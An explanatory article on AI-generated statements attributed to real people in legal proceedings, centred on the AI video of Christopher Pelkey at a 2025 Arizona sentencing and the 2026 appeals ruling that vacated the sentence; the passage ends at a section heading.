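# AI-Generated Statements Attributed to Real People in Legal and Official Proceedings

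## How courts take statements and how a digital replica is made

An AI-generated statement attributed to a real person is a text, recording or video that software wrote, voiced or animated and that someone presents as the words of a particular real person. Courts, legislatures and government agencies now receive such statements. Some come from relatives of the dead. Christopher Pelkey's family, for example, played an AI-generated video of him at an Arizona sentencing in May 2025. Others come from litigants, lawyers, officials and campaigners who use software to write or speak for a living person, with or without that person's knowledge.

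A *digital replica* is a synthetic image or voice that its maker intends people to recognise as a specific real person. *Attribution* means presenting words as a named person's own, whoever or whatever wrote them. Attribution doesn't require a replica. For example, a chatbot can draft an affidavit, a witness can sign it, and the court will read the text as the witness's own account. How much damage a wrong attribution does depends on how the institution normally checks statements, and these checks vary widely between institutions.

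### Kinds of statement and their safeguards

Courts check testimony at trial most closely. Under the Federal Rules of Evidence, as amended to December 2024, ordinary witnesses may testify only about matters they know personally. They must first swear or affirm to tell the truth, in a form "designed to impress that duty on the witness's conscience". The opposing lawyer then cross-examines them, usually with leading questions, on the subject of their testimony and anything that affects their credibility. State courts have their own rules, many of them similar to the federal ones. These safeguards depend on having a person in the room who remembers something, can contradict themselves and risks a perjury charge. A replica reading a script has no memory of the events for a lawyer to test.

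Interpretation is the one ordinary case in which another person speaks a witness's words to the court. An interpreter must be qualified and must swear to make a true translation. The 2024 text has no equivalent requirement for the operator of a cloned voice.

The rule against hearsay protects the chance to cross-examine. Hearsay is a statement that someone (the *declarant*) made outside the current trial or hearing, and that a party offers as evidence that the statement is true. If a neighbour testifies "Tom told me the brakes had failed", and the party calling the neighbour wants to prove that they had, Tom's remark is hearsay. Courts exclude hearsay unless an exception applies.

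Several hearsay exceptions apply when the speaker has died. A federal court may admit the person's earlier testimony if the opponent had the opportunity and a similar motive to question it then. In a homicide prosecution or a civil case, it may admit what the person said about the cause of their death while believing they were about to die. It may also admit a remark so damaging to the speaker's own interests that a reasonable person would have made it only if it were true. A residual exception covers other statements with "sufficient guarantees of trustworthiness", provided the other side gets notice. All of these exceptions require a statement the person actually made, so they don't cover what a relative believes the person would have said.

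The definitions also depend on authorship. Under the federal rules, a "statement" is a *person's* assertion, and the declarant is the person who made it. If a sister writes a script and a clone of her brother's voice delivers it, the sister is the declarant on the plain wording of the rules. If a language model (software that generates text in answer to a prompt) composes the words and nobody adopts them, it is hard to identify a declarant. A proposed federal rule on machine-generated evidence would address part of that gap.

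Authentication means showing that an item of evidence is what the party offering it, the *proponent*, claims it is. The standard is low, since the proponent needs only enough evidence to support such a finding. The objecting party, the *opponent*, may still challenge the item afterwards. For a recorded voice, the opinion of someone who has heard the speaker before can be enough. The federal rules took effect in 1975, when a voice that sounded like a particular person's was decent evidence that the person had spoken.

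An affidavit is a written statement that the signer swears to before a notary or another officer. The signer is under oath but can't be cross-examined while a judge is reading it. Judges rely on affidavits to issue warrants and decide motions, but at trial an affidavit offered to prove that its contents are true is ordinarily hearsay. Lawyers often draft affidavits for their witnesses, and did so long before language models existed. This practice depends on the signer reading the draft, correcting it and adopting it as true.

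Lawyers do not make legal arguments under oath, because argument is not evidence. They speak openly on behalf of somebody else, and the opponent's reply, the judge's own reading of the authorities and the threat of sanctions or professional discipline keep them honest. Public comment has fewer safeguards. People who write to an agency about a proposed regulation or speak at a legislative hearing usually do so without an oath and with little or no check on who they are. An official can weigh the reasoning in a comment without knowing who wrote it, but an official counting how many residents object to a pipeline has to rely on the names as evidence.

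The last kind of statement is the *victim impact statement*, in which a victim or the victim's family describes to a sentencing court the harm a crime did. Libertarian Guide's *Should a Killer's Victim Be Able to "Speak" at a Sentencing* sets out the case that these statements inform the judge, with relatives giving "a quick glimpse of the life" the defendant ended. Justice O'Connor used that phrase in *Payne v. Tennessee*, the 1991 Supreme Court decision on such evidence. In comments to Martinson (2025) for *AI Video Pushes Boundaries Of Victim Impact Statements*, Renée Williams, who heads the National Center for Victims of Crime, put healing ahead of any influence on the sentence.

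Arizona gives victims unusual freedom when they address the court. Under the Arizona Legislature's *Sentencing; victims' right to be heard*, victims speak "not as a witness", do not have to give either side or the judge an advance copy, and are not cross-examined. The prosecution and the defence may each "explain, support or deny" the statement. A neighbouring provision, in FindLaw's *Victim's discretion; form of statement*, lets victims choose to speak, write, or submit audio, video or other digital media. An Arizona family can therefore bring a video the defence has never seen, and the defence's remedy is to answer it on the spot. That may be workable when the statement describes a funeral or lost income, but a claim about what a dead man would feel is much harder to deny.

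### Sentencing and due process

The Federal Rules of Evidence, except those on privilege, do not apply to sentencing, bail decisions or arrest warrants. Sentencing is exempt because guilt is no longer in dispute and a judge choosing a term within a range wants to know about the offender's life and the harm done. Much of that information comes in letters and reports that a trial court would exclude. In *Williams v. New York* (1949), the Supreme Court let a sentencing judge rely on such out-of-court information even though the defendant had not cross-examined its sources.

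Judges are also supposed to be better than jurors at discounting weak material. Kim (2025), in *After an Arizona man was shot*, quotes Maura Grossman, a University of Waterloo professor who studies AI in litigation. She argues on similar grounds that the Pelkey video had a more limited impact because it was presented to a judge, and not as evidence as such.

The remaining protection is due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. In *Townsend v. Burke* (1948) the Supreme Court set aside the sentence of a man without a lawyer because the judge had relied on false assumptions about the man's criminal record. Lower courts have turned this idea into a test of reliability. Punch and Jurists' *U.S. v. Robinson* (1998) summarises one federal appeals decision as allowing a sentencing judge to use information that would be inadmissible at trial if it has "sufficient indicia of reliability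 to support its probable accuracy".

Probable accuracy is hard to establish for a replica. A court can check a letter's claim that the defendant repaid the victim against a bank statement, but it can't look up what a dead person would have said. The Arizona Court of Appeals ordered a new sentencing in the Pelkey case in September 2026 because it found the video unreliable, according to CBS News' *Sentence tossed after man killed in 2021 "speaks" in AI video*. Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026) quotes the court's holding that the judge's consideration of the video made the procedure "fundamentally unfair".

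Defendants separately object to the emotional force of victim impact evidence in cases that don't involve AI. In *State v. Mayo* (Arizona Court of Appeals, 2026), a petitioner who had received the 25-year maximum under a plea agreement argued that "overly emotional and dramatic" victim impact evidence had violated due process.

### Making a replica

The Pelkey video is a useful example because its makers described how they made it. The software called for a long, clear recording of Pelkey's voice and a photograph of him looking straight at the camera. Kim reports that the family had neither, so the makers worked from a video of about four and a half minutes and the photograph from his funeral.

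The voice is a *voice clone*, a synthetic voice that software generates from recordings of a real person's speech. A typical system converts the recording into numbers that represent pitch, timbre and accent, and a text-to-speech model then turns any typed sentence into audio with those characteristics. The speaker need never have said any of the words. By March 2025 the tools could produce realistic audio from "just a few seconds of a sample", according to Jikguard's *Most AI voice cloning tools aren't safe from scammers, Consumer Reports finds* (2025). A sample that short can capture timbre but seldom includes a laugh. Pelkey's laugh was especially hard to recreate because most clips of him were full of background noise.

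The face starts as a still image. Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, told Notebookcheck that the makers used Stable Diffusion, a widely available image generator, with an add-on technique called low-rank adaptation. The technique leaves the large model's existing weights unchanged and trains a small correction to some of them. For a matrix W of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, the adapted version is W + BA, where B might be 1,000 by 8 and A 8 by 1,000, so training adjusts 16,000 numbers instead of a million. This is why a fairly small set of pictures can be enough to train a general image model to produce one man's face. Another model then predicts from the audio how the lips, jaw and head would move, and renders the frames.

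A digital replica also requires a script. Wales wrote this one, but the same voice model and animation could use text taken from the dead man's letters or generated by a chatbot given those letters.

The next step is editing, which requires considerable judgement. The makers removed a pair of sunglasses from Pelkey's hat, trimmed his beard, which had been confusing the software, and inserted the laugh. The finished video ran to nearly four minutes and took a few days to make. Martinson reports that Wales's husband and his business partner, who did the work, had made similar videos of dead founders and chief executives for corporate clients, so a beginner may need longer. Cost is less of an obstacle. Jerry Bui, a digital forensics expert, told Martinson that free tools exist and that the quality depends heavily on the person using them.

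When researchers last compared companies that sell voice cloning, they found few checks on whose voice a customer had uploaded. In March 2025 Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* found that four of six firms failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. Those four (ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo) only asked users to tick a box or make a similar declaration that they had the legal right to the voice, according to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025). Descript made users read and record a consent statement, which the investigators thought was easy to get round. Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning* points out that the sample was small, that the study relied partly on what the companies reported about themselves, and that some never replied. Still, the investigators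 also tested the sign-up process directly by cloning an employee's voice from existing audio, and that result doesn't depend on answers to a questionnaire.

### Words, voice and face

Different parts of a digital replica can have different makers. In the video of Chris Pelkey, his sister wrote the words, and software generated the voice and moving face from genuine recordings and photography. The words can also be delivered without the replica. "Chris' sentiment does not change," the sister told Gault (2026), in *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge*, and she is prepared to read the same words herself at the new sentencing.

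A replica's voice and face convey meaning beyond the words of the script. Melanie Foote of Kentucky's public defender agency warned in Martinson's article that generative AI may add inflection, tone or facial expressions that don't belong to the person. A sentence about forgiveness, for example, can sound weary or warm. If the scriptwriter did not specify the tone, the software set it, and the judge hears that tone as the dead man's own.

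A hypothetical case shows why the components need separate treatment. A drunk driver kills a man named Daniel. His widow, Marta, writes a page of what she is sure he would want the sentencing judge to hear, and plays it in a clone of his voice. Lewis, who saw the crash, asks a language model to draft his affidavit for the family's civil claim, skims the draft and signs it.

Marta knew Daniel for years and wrote the page herself, but he never saw it, and the cloned voice makes her belief sound like his own testimony. Lewis has sworn to the affidavit, which has no synthetic voice or face, and can answer questions about it. However, the model added that the car's headlights were off, a plausible detail for a night-time crash, and Lewis never noticed the headlights. A judge who learns that Marta's recording uses an AI voice knows roughly what to discount, but learning that AI helped with Lewis's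 affidavit doesn't show which sentences Lewis can vouch for. Cross-examination might well expose the added detail about the headlights, but it can't establish Daniel's view of Marta's page.

### Consent, disclosure and fidelity

*Consent* is permission for the specific use and wording, given by the person portrayed or someone entitled to give it. A customer who ticks a consent box on a cloning site is only claiming that someone else gave permission. Even a recorded consent statement shows only that the speaker agreed to be cloned, not that they agreed to address a judge. If the person has died, it is unclear who, if anyone, can consent on their behalf.

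*Disclosure* means telling the decision-maker and the other side what is synthetic, who wrote the words and how the item was made. It is more useful before the hearing, because a label that first appears on the courtroom screen informs everyone but leaves the opponent no time to respond. Paul Grimm, a retired federal judge, told Martinson that he would have wanted notice of an AI video beforehand, so that he could review it and defence counsel could object.

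*Fidelity* is how closely a statement matches what the person said, or would have said, on the matter. A transcript, letter or recording can confirm what someone said, but what they would have said must be inferred from their character and past remarks. That inference may be good, and a sister may be the best person to make it, but there is no original to compare it with.

A statement can pass any one of these tests and fail another. Lewis consented to every word of his affidavit by signing it, but the sentence about the headlights is still not his account, so it fails on fidelity. A litigant might have a replica of his own face deliver an argument he wrote himself. He has consented and fidelity is close to perfect, but disclosure fails if he doesn't tell the judges they are watching a replica. A prosecutor might play a murdered woman's real diary entries in a clone of her voice, with a full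 written explanation of how the recording was made. This meets the tests of fidelity and disclosure, but it fails on consent if the prosecutor didn't ask anyone who might speak for her.

Consumer Reports recommended that voice-cloning companies require a unique spoken consent statement and watermark the audio they generate, as Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025) reported. The spoken statement is evidence of consent and the watermark helps with disclosure, but neither helps establish whether the words are right.

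### Openly synthetic material and deepfakes

Material is *openly synthetic* when the person presenting it tells the decision-maker that AI made it. A *deepfake* is synthetic audio, image or video that someone passes off as genuine. The same file can be either, depending on how it is presented. An openly synthetic video becomes a deepfake if someone cuts the opening announcement and sends the rest to a person who has never heard of the case. Technical examination may not help the recipient detect this. Bui told Martinson in 2025 that forensic examiners could no longer tell the best generated video from real footage.

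Authentication is the natural defence against a deepfake. The proponent claims that it is a genuine recording of a particular person on a particular day, and the opponent can try to show that this is false. The same rule is almost no help against openly synthetic material, because the proponent describes it accurately, as when a family presents a video of their brother as one they made with AI. An opponent has to object on some other ground, such as hearsay or unfair prejudice at a trial, or unreliability at a sentencing.

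Trial courts allow material that everyone knows is constructed, such as a diagram or an animation, to help jurors follow the evidence. Since December 2024 a federal rule has covered these *illustrative aids*, which are not evidence and normally stay out of the jury room during deliberations. An animation of a crash based on an engineer's testimony would qualify, but a replica of the dead driver giving his opinion of the defendant would not, because no witness has given the evidence it would illustrate.

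## The AI video of Christopher Pelkey at a 2025 sentencing

On 13 November 2021, Christopher Pelkey and Gabriel Horcasitas stopped at the same red light in Chandler, Arizona. Pelkey, a 37-year-old Army veteran, got out of his truck and walked towards Horcasitas's car, and Horcasitas shot him, according to records cited in CBS News' *Man murdered in 2021 "speaks" at killer's sentencing hearing*. The defence emphasised Pelkey's behaviour just before the shooting. Horcasitas's lawyer, Jason Lamm, said numerous witnesses had testified that Pelkey's last words were a challenge to fight, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Chris Pelkey's AI-generated victim impact statement draws criticism*.

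Horcasitas first stood trial in 2023. The jury found him guilty, but a court vacated the verdicts because prosecutors had withheld text messages from Pelkey's phone, according to Bot Mutiny's account of the later appeal. Brown (2026) reports in *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer's sentencing unfair* that a second jury rejected his claim of self-defence at the 2025 retrial and convicted him of manslaughter. He also faced sentencing on one count of endangerment, to which, according to Martinson, he had pleaded guilty.

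Pelkey's family sat through both trials under instructions not to cry or react in front of the jurors, a strain his sister, Stacey Wales, described in Michigan Public's *Family shows AI video of slain victim as an impact statement* (2025). The sentencing was the family's first chance to respond to how he had been portrayed in court.

### The script

For two years Wales had kept a list of things to say at the sentencing. Her lawyer, Jessica Gattuso, who represents crime victims, advised her to show the judge her brother as a complete person, so Wales contacted people from every part of his life, including an elementary school teacher, his prom date and soldiers who had served with him. She collected 48 statements but got stuck when she tried to write her own.

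She struggled partly because she had not forgiven Horcasitas. "I'm not there yet," she told Michigan Public, although she could hear her brother in her head forgiving him. She was also torn between what she felt and what she thought the judge would want to hear. Writing as her brother was easier, which gave her the idea for the video. Her husband, Tim, recoiled at first. "Stacey, you're asking a lot," he told her, according to 404 Media's *I Loved That AI*.

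Tim Wales and his business partner, Scott Yentzer, then built the replica with a mixture of mainstream and proprietary AI tools. Notebookcheck listed "generative AI scripting tools" among them, but Stacey Wales told Gault that she, not AI, wrote the words. Her account is the better evidence because she was there, and it means that a named person could have answered questions about every line.

Wales told Martinson that she included only what she knew of her brother's beliefs. She was fairly sure he would have said "I forgive you, dude", but she thought only he could make that choice, so in the script he says he believes in forgiveness in general. She also left out any request for a particular sentence, because she thought he would have wanted Horcasitas to serve some years in prison but had no idea whether he would have wanted seven, ten and a half or something in between.

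The script was unusually careful, given that nobody was going to check it. But it left the family making two different appeals to the same judge. They were angry and demanded the maximum sentence when they spoke for themselves, but the Pelkey in the video was gracious and asked for nothing. Wales may well have represented both positions honestly. Still, a judge can allow for a sister's grief when she demands the maximum, and it is much harder to know what to allow for when a dead man seems to bear no grudge.

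### The hearing on 1 May 2025

Wales called Gattuso about the video the night before the hearing. Gattuso hesitated because she had never heard of anyone doing this in an Arizona court and worried about how people would take it. After watching it, she thought the court should see it.

Nobody told Judge Todd Lang or the defence about the AI video beforehand. According to KVIA, Lamm said he had received no advance notice. Arizona law did not entitle him to any. Gattuso told Martinson that she was "freaking out a little bit" as the video began because she didn't know how Lang or Lamm would react.

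More than 20 people gathered in the Phoenix courtroom. Lang had nearly 50 written statements about Pelkey, and ten people spoke for Pelkey while a slideshow showed him with his family, in the Army and on a church mission trip. Pelkey's brother also read the court a statement that Pelkey had written. Wales came last. She told the judge that she had kept imagining what her brother would say to the court, and then started the video.

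The video opened with the replica disclosing that it was "a version of Chris Pelkey recreated through AI" and that it used his picture and voice profile. Wales then had the replica thank the people who had written statements or come to the hearing. The makers also included genuine footage of Pelkey, so the judge saw both the real man and the replica within four minutes. At one point the replica described the video as "a true representation" of who Pelkey was, and "not how the courtroom portrayed" him.

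In the best-known passage, the replica addressed "Gabriel Horcasitas, the man who shot me" and said it was a shame that the two men had met in those circumstances. "In another life, we probably could have been friends," it said. It went on, "I believe in forgiveness and in God who forgives", and added that Pelkey always had and still did. At the end of the video, the replica advised people to love one another and live life to the fullest, then said it was going fishing.

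The room was mostly quiet, though a few people cried softly. Wales thought Lang was "fixated" on the screen. When she sat down, her brother John hugged her and told her this was what Chris would have said. Her 14-year-old son thanked her, because he had needed to hear from his uncle one last time.

Lamm did not object to the video. He remembered thinking, "Is this really happening? This is cringe". Surprise was probably only part of the reason, since he did object that day to Tim Wales's statement, arguing that Tim had dodged attempts to serve him with a subpoena to testify. Lamm said victims have so much freedom in Arizona that he had no basis for objecting to the video. He may have been right about the statute, but a sentence can still breach due process even when the victims have complied with the statute. Because he did not object, the appeals court later reviewed the video only for fundamental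 error.

### What the judge said

Lang told the family, "I loved that AI," and thanked them for it. He said he felt the video was genuine, and that Pelkey's "obvious forgiveness of Mr. Horcasitas reflects the character I heard about today". PetaPixel's *Slain Man's AI-Generated Avatar Delivered a First-of-its-Kind Victim Statement in Court* (2025) quotes him at greater length. He reminded the family how angry they had been and that they had demanded the maximum. He credited them with letting Pelkey "speak from his heart as you saw it", and said he "didn't hear him asking for the maximum sentence".

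Lang's phrase "as you saw it" suggests he understood that the family had written the words in the video. But he also seems to have slipped into talking as though he had heard from Pelkey himself, referring to "his obvious forgiveness" and to what he did not hear *him* ask for.

Wales had deliberately left out the forgiveness he found obvious. Others also described messages that are not in the quoted script. Gattuso called the video "a message of forgiveness", and Gault wrote that the avatar forgives the killer. According to Libertarian Guide, the video appeared to ask the judge for leniency. Pereira (2025), in *Murder victim 'speaks' beyond the grave in AI generated video at sentencing*, reported that it sought forgiveness, which would make Pelkey the one apologising.

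The most likely explanation is the use of the first person. "Chris believed in forgiveness", spoken by his sister, describes his character, but "I believe in forgiveness", spoken in his own voice to the man who shot him, comes very close to forgiving that man. Wales had separated the two by what the sentence literally asserts, but the replica's delivery led listeners to hear it as forgiveness.

Wales later complained that a soundbite had misrepresented Lang, who Wales said spoke for about half an hour and mentioned the video once. Bot Mutiny notes that the passage the appeals court quoted in its opinion refers to the video several times. Wales's point about proportion is better, since the video was only one part of a long hearing with many other speakers.

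### The sentence

Lang sentenced Horcasitas to 10.5 years for manslaughter, remarking as he imposed the term, "That's more than the State asked for." The appeals court's opinion confirms that the State asked for nine years and the defence for seven. Press reports differ on the State's request. PetaPixel also gives it as nine years, but ABA Journal's *Likeness of man killed in road-rage incident gives impact statement at sentencing* cites a local station for a sentence one year above the request, which implies 9.5.

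Reports also differ on whether 10.5 years was the maximum. Several outlets said it was, but Martinson gives Arizona's range for manslaughter as seven to 21 years, which makes 10.5 look fairly lenient. The figure is the *presumptive* term, the default that a judge can raise for aggravating factors, such as particular cruelty, or lower for mitigating ones, such as remorse. Prosecutors had alleged no aggravating factors, so 10.5 years was the longest sentence Lang could impose.

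The video therefore cannot have pushed the sentence above the normal level, but it may have kept Lang from going lower. If seven years was the realistic minimum, the video could have made the sentence up to three and a half years longer.

Lamm concluded that Lang had in effect used the victim statement as an aggravating factor, which the law did not permit without notice from the State. He told Martinson that Lang had found three mitigating factors, and that the video had cancelled out things including remorse and a clean criminal record. Lamm reasoned that a judge who finds mitigating factors and no aggravating ones, but still imposes the longest available sentence, must have considered something else.

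The argument is reasonable but not conclusive. Lang may have thought the mitigation too weak to justify a shorter term, or found the other speakers and the written statements more persuasive than the video. A message of forgiveness also seems unlikely to lengthen a sentence, but it could. A judge who has just watched a likeable man joke about going fishing may feel his death more keenly and punish it more heavily, even if the man speaks of forgiveness.

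Lang gave Horcasitas a longer manslaughter sentence than prosecutors had requested but was more lenient overall. Horcasitas also received more than two years for endangerment, and Lang let him serve the two terms at the same time, whereas prosecutors had wanted them served consecutively. Nine years for manslaughter plus two for endangerment would have been at least 11, so by Lamm's account his client will serve less time than the State requested.

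The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Wales wanted the judge to learn about her brother's humanity, and she told Gault in 2026 that she had meant to sway the judge. She has never claimed the video was only for the family's benefit. Trying to move a judge is ordinary for a victim's relative, so the objection has to be to the means she used.

### First reactions

Lamm filed a notice of appeal within hours. A few days later Wales posted the video on YouTube, and national news organisations soon covered it. She said making it was cathartic and gave her the strength to look at photographs of her brother again.

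Gattuso defended the video mainly by arguing that it wasn't very different from the slideshow. She and the victims' advocate Renée Williams thought the video was no more prejudicial than a spoken or written statement, and pointed out that a defendant can answer with statements of his own. Horcasitas spoke at the hearing, as did three people on his behalf, and six more sent letters. According to Lamm, Lang accepted that Horcasitas's remorse was sincere.

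A photograph of a dead man in uniform can make a judge cry as well as any replica can, so the comparison with a slideshow holds for emotional force, but not for content. A family can choose flattering photographs, but they can't use them to have the victim tell the defendant that the two could have been friends. Lamm argued to FOX 10 Phoenix that a photograph or genuine video gives a court some sign of reliability, whereas the maker of a likeness can have it say "absolutely anything you want". He compared the result to Geppetto putting words in Pinocchio's mouth.

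Jennifer Sellitti, New Jersey's chief public defender, stated the objection more precisely in Martinson's article. She said that even under the relaxed rules of a sentencing, a witness can't tell the court what somebody else thinks about a subject without having discussed it with them. Pelkey never had the chance to discuss being shot. She added that trauma changes people, and that some lifelong supporters of the death penalty have turned against it after a murder in their own family. She also worried that a replica in a future video might demand a long sentence. Nothing in Arizona law would have stopped Wales from writing such a script. Gattuso and Williams accepted that some replicas would be improper, such as a gory one or one describing a crime that nobody witnessed.

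Academics were less concerned. Maura Grossman told Michigan Public that she saw no major legal or ethical problem in the case. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, thought statements that sincerely try to represent a dead victim were "probably the least objectionable" use of AI to make false videos. Libertarian Guide called the video a useful innovation that courts should generally allow, within reasonable limits. Marchant was comparing such statements with malicious deepfakes, and almost any openly synthetic tribute looks good beside those. A sentencing judge instead has to compare the replica with the same words read aloud by the sister who wrote them.

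### Consent, disclosure and fidelity on the day

Pelkey did not consent to the video or approve its script, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that he ever discussed a replica. In 2025, Melanie Foote of Kentucky's public defender agency raised the concern that using victims' likenesses without permission could victimise them again. The only permission available was his family's, and whether relatives can give it is a separate legal question. Working on the video made Wales think about her own death, and one evening she recorded nine minutes of herself talking and laughing in her closet in case her family ever needed her voice.

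The family disclosed the use of AI fairly well in the courtroom but badly beforehand. The video's opening line identified the face and voice as synthetic. It did not name the scriptwriter, but Wales's introduction made her role reasonably clear, and Lang's "as you saw it" suggests he understood it. With a day's notice, defence lawyer Lamm could have asked Lang to watch the video privately first or to have Wales read the script instead. The rules did not require the family to give notice, so the fault lies mostly with the rules.

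Some lines in the video are more faithful to Pelkey than others. The claim that he believed in forgiveness is well supported, because dozens of people who knew him had written to the court and his brother recognised the sentiment at once. Lamm's evidence about the challenge to fight doesn't refute it, since a man can believe in forgiveness and still lose his temper at a red light. But "I still do" implies that his belief survived the shooting, which nobody could know. The line about being friends in another life is a generous guess.

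The weakest line is the claim that the video is a true representation of Pelkey, unlike the portrayal of him in court. It presents Pelkey as vouching for a script he never saw and disputing sworn testimony. Wales could have made the same complaint about the trial in her own name.

Sellitti suggested two alternatives that would have avoided most of these problems. Wales could have told the judge herself that her brother believed in forgiveness, or the replica could have read something he wrote about it while he was alive. The family had at least one statement by Pelkey, which his brother read aloud at the hearing.

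## The 2026 Arizona ruling that vacated the sentence

On 30 September 2026, in *State v. Horcasitas*, No. 1 CA-CR 25-0191, the Arizona Court of Appeals affirmed Gabriel Horcasitas's manslaughter conviction but vacated his 10.5-year sentence and ordered a new sentencing. Bot Mutiny quotes the three judges as writing that "no Arizona case has addressed" whether an AI-generated depiction of a victim is admissible as victim impact evidence. The court published the opinion, so Arizona trial judges have to follow it. Courts in other states may find it persuasive but don't have to follow it.

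The technology was new, but American courts had been debating for almost forty years how much a sentencer should hear about a victim's life and the family's grief.

### Victim impact evidence before AI

In *Booth v. Maryland* (1987), the US Supreme Court voted five to four to ban victim impact statements from death penalty sentencing. John Booth and an accomplice had robbed and killed an elderly couple in Baltimore, and the jury heard a report of what the couple's relatives had told a state official. It described the couple, the effect of their deaths on the family, and the relatives' opinions of the crime and the killers. The majority thought that a killer often knows nothing about his victim's character or family, so these have little bearing on how much he is to blame. It also worried that a defendant's life might depend on how articulate the relatives were, and that he could hardly answer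 them without attacking the victim.

The court overruled most of *Booth* four years later in *Payne v. Tennessee*. Pervis Payne had killed a young mother and her two-year-old daughter, and a grandmother testified that the surviving three-year-old son cried for them. Defendants in capital cases can present almost anything about their own lives in mitigation, and the new majority thought it unfair to keep jurors from hearing about the victim. It kept *Booth*'s ban on relatives' opinions about the crime, the defendant and the right sentence. It also noted that due process would still protect a defendant from evidence "so unduly prejudicial that it renders the trial fundamentally unfair".

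The policy debate over victim impact statements continued after *Payne*. A FindLaw columnist set out the case that punishment exists partly to address the family's loss, so relatives have a stake in the hearing. The same columnist had argued against the statements, on the grounds that a juror who hears a grieving relative and then votes for life imprisonment in effect insults that relative.

Memorial videos made the problem harder. In *Kelly v. California* (2008), a prosecutor showed a capital jury a 20-minute film about Sara Weir, a murdered 19-year-old. It combined photographs and home video with her mother's narration and music by Enya. It ended with Weir's gravestone and people riding horses in Alberta, the kind of heaven where her mother said she belonged. The California Supreme Court upheld the death sentence, and the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Justice Stevens wrote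 separately that when music, photographs or video enhance victim impact evidence, the risk of unfair prejudice "quickly becomes overwhelming". Justice Breyer wanted to take the case so that the US Supreme Court could begin setting limits on such evidence.

Because the court refused, the states set their own limits. The highest criminal court in Texas had already rejected a 17-minute montage of about 140 photographs in *Salazar v. State* (2002), remarking that the punishment phase "is not a memorial service for the victim". But apart from the music and editing, everything in these films was genuine, and Weir's mother spoke as herself. The judges who objected to the films did so because of their emotional force, and none had to decide what to do about a victim who appeared to say something new.

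Arizona voters put a Victims' Bill of Rights into the state constitution in 1990, including a right to be heard at sentencing. If the crime killed someone, state law treats close relatives, including siblings, as victims. Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, therefore had her own right to address the judge and could exercise it without speaking as her brother. In *The Victims' Rights Mismatch*, the law professor Lee Kovarsky describes it as a puzzle that the movement for victims' rights succeeded largely in response to killings, even though those rights are easiest to justify for living people. Kovarsky thinks that even if the dead have some enforceable rights, a right of expression can't reasonably be one of them.

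A state constitution can't override the federal one. An Arizona appeals court held in *Romley v. Superior Court* (1992) that a victim's state rights must give way when they conflict with a defendant's federal right to due process. Arizona's rule allowing victims to use any digital format was therefore not enough by itself to decide the Pelkey case.

The closest Arizona precedent was *State v. Rose* (2013). The defendant had murdered a police officer, and the victim impact evidence at his sentencing included photographs of the officer's young children at the graveside. The Arizona Supreme Court thought the photographs were close to impermissible but upheld the death sentence.

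### The arguments on appeal

Horcasitas's trial lawyer, Jason Lamm, expected the appeals court to consider whether Judge Todd Lang had improperly relied on the video, according to a 2025 report in The Copper Courier. The docket in the Arizona Court of Appeals' *State v. Horcasitas* (2026) shows that in August 2025 the parties jointly asked to pause the appeal so that the trial court could settle what the record contained. The pause lasted until early November. Horcasitas's appellate lawyer, Kristen Reller, filed the opening brief in February 2026.

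In May, three of Pelkey's relatives filed their own brief through Jessica Gattuso, the lawyer who had approved the video for court. In most criminal appeals, only the prosecution answers the defendant, but here Reller had to reply to two sets of lawyers defending the video.

Reller argued that Lang had violated due process by relying on the video. The defence said the replica carried "undue emotional weight" and that its lifelike form gave it "an authority and authenticity" that affected Lang psychologically. According to Brown, the defence also argued that Pelkey had never made the statements.

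The State argued that the video was reliable because it showed what Wales believed her brother would have said, and the two had been close. The State also pointed out that the script was consistent with the statement Pelkey had written, which his brother read at the hearing. CBS News reported that prosecutors and Gattuso both called the video an accurate representation of Pelkey's character. Mealey's *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026) reports that they also argued the video was clearly credited as Wales's work and was no different from other sentencing videos.

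These arguments don't fit together well. If the video was plainly Wales's work, it was evidence of what Wales believed, and Lang could have given it the weight he would give any loving sister's opinion. But its makers presented it as Pelkey's own view, and to claim that it accurately represented him is to defend it as his view. The comparison with his written statement has a similar weakness, because Lang had already heard that statement, so anything the video added must have come from Wales.

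### How the panel reasoned

Presiding Judge D. Steven Williams, Judge Anni Hill Foster and Vice Chief Judge David Weinzweig agreed with the defence. They began with the fact that Lamm had not objected to the video at the hearing, which made the appeal harder for Horcasitas. An Arizona appeals court normally reviews a complaint that was not raised in the trial court only for *fundamental error*. The Arizona Supreme Court explained the test in *State v. Henderson* (2005) and *State v. Escalante* (2018). The defendant must show that the trial court made an error, and that the error went to the foundation of the case, took away a right essential to the defence, or was so serious that a fair trial was impossible. Unless the error made a fair trial impossible, the defendant must also show prejudice, meaning that a reasonable decision-maker could have reached a different result without it.

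The test is strict to discourage lawyers from staying silent in the hope of a good result and saving the complaint for an appeal. A lawyer whose client has apparently been forgiven on screen has some reason to stay silent. Lamm said he did not object because Arizona law gave him no grounds to do so.

The panel then distinguished the real footage of Pelkey from the synthetic footage and said Lang was allowed to consider the real clips. Families in Arizona can therefore still play home movies at a sentencing.

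The panel compared the synthetic part with the graveside photographs in *Rose* and wrote that "the AI video crossed that line". The photographs had recorded a real moment in the lives of the officer's children, but the panel said the video "does not reflect actual events" and came from "the imaginings of the victim's sister". Gault's headline attributes the phrase "undue emotional weight" to the court, but Bot Mutiny and Brown both attribute it to the defence. The difference is important because an objection to emotion alone would also raise concerns about home movies.

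The panel objected mainly to attribution, writing that the video "erases the interpretive distance" between what the family believed the victim would have said and the victim's own voice and opinions. A judge who hears "my brother would have forgiven you" knows that the speaker is interpreting someone else. She may be wrong, or generous because she wants to remember him that way, and the judge can allow for either. The replica gave Lang Wales's conclusion about what the victim would have said, without any reminder that it was her interpretation.

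The panel was concerned not only with whether the replica's words were likely to match Pelkey's opinions, but also with whether Lang was hearing a statement by Pelkey. Wales's belief about her brother may have been entirely sound, but it was false to present it as his statement, because he made none. The State could reply that relatives routinely speculate at sentencings without being asked for proof. They say that a son would have been a wonderful father, or that a husband would have wanted his killer to get help, and the replica's content was no less reliable than that. This reply works if reliability means only the likelihood that the words match Pelkey's opinions.

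### The disclaimer

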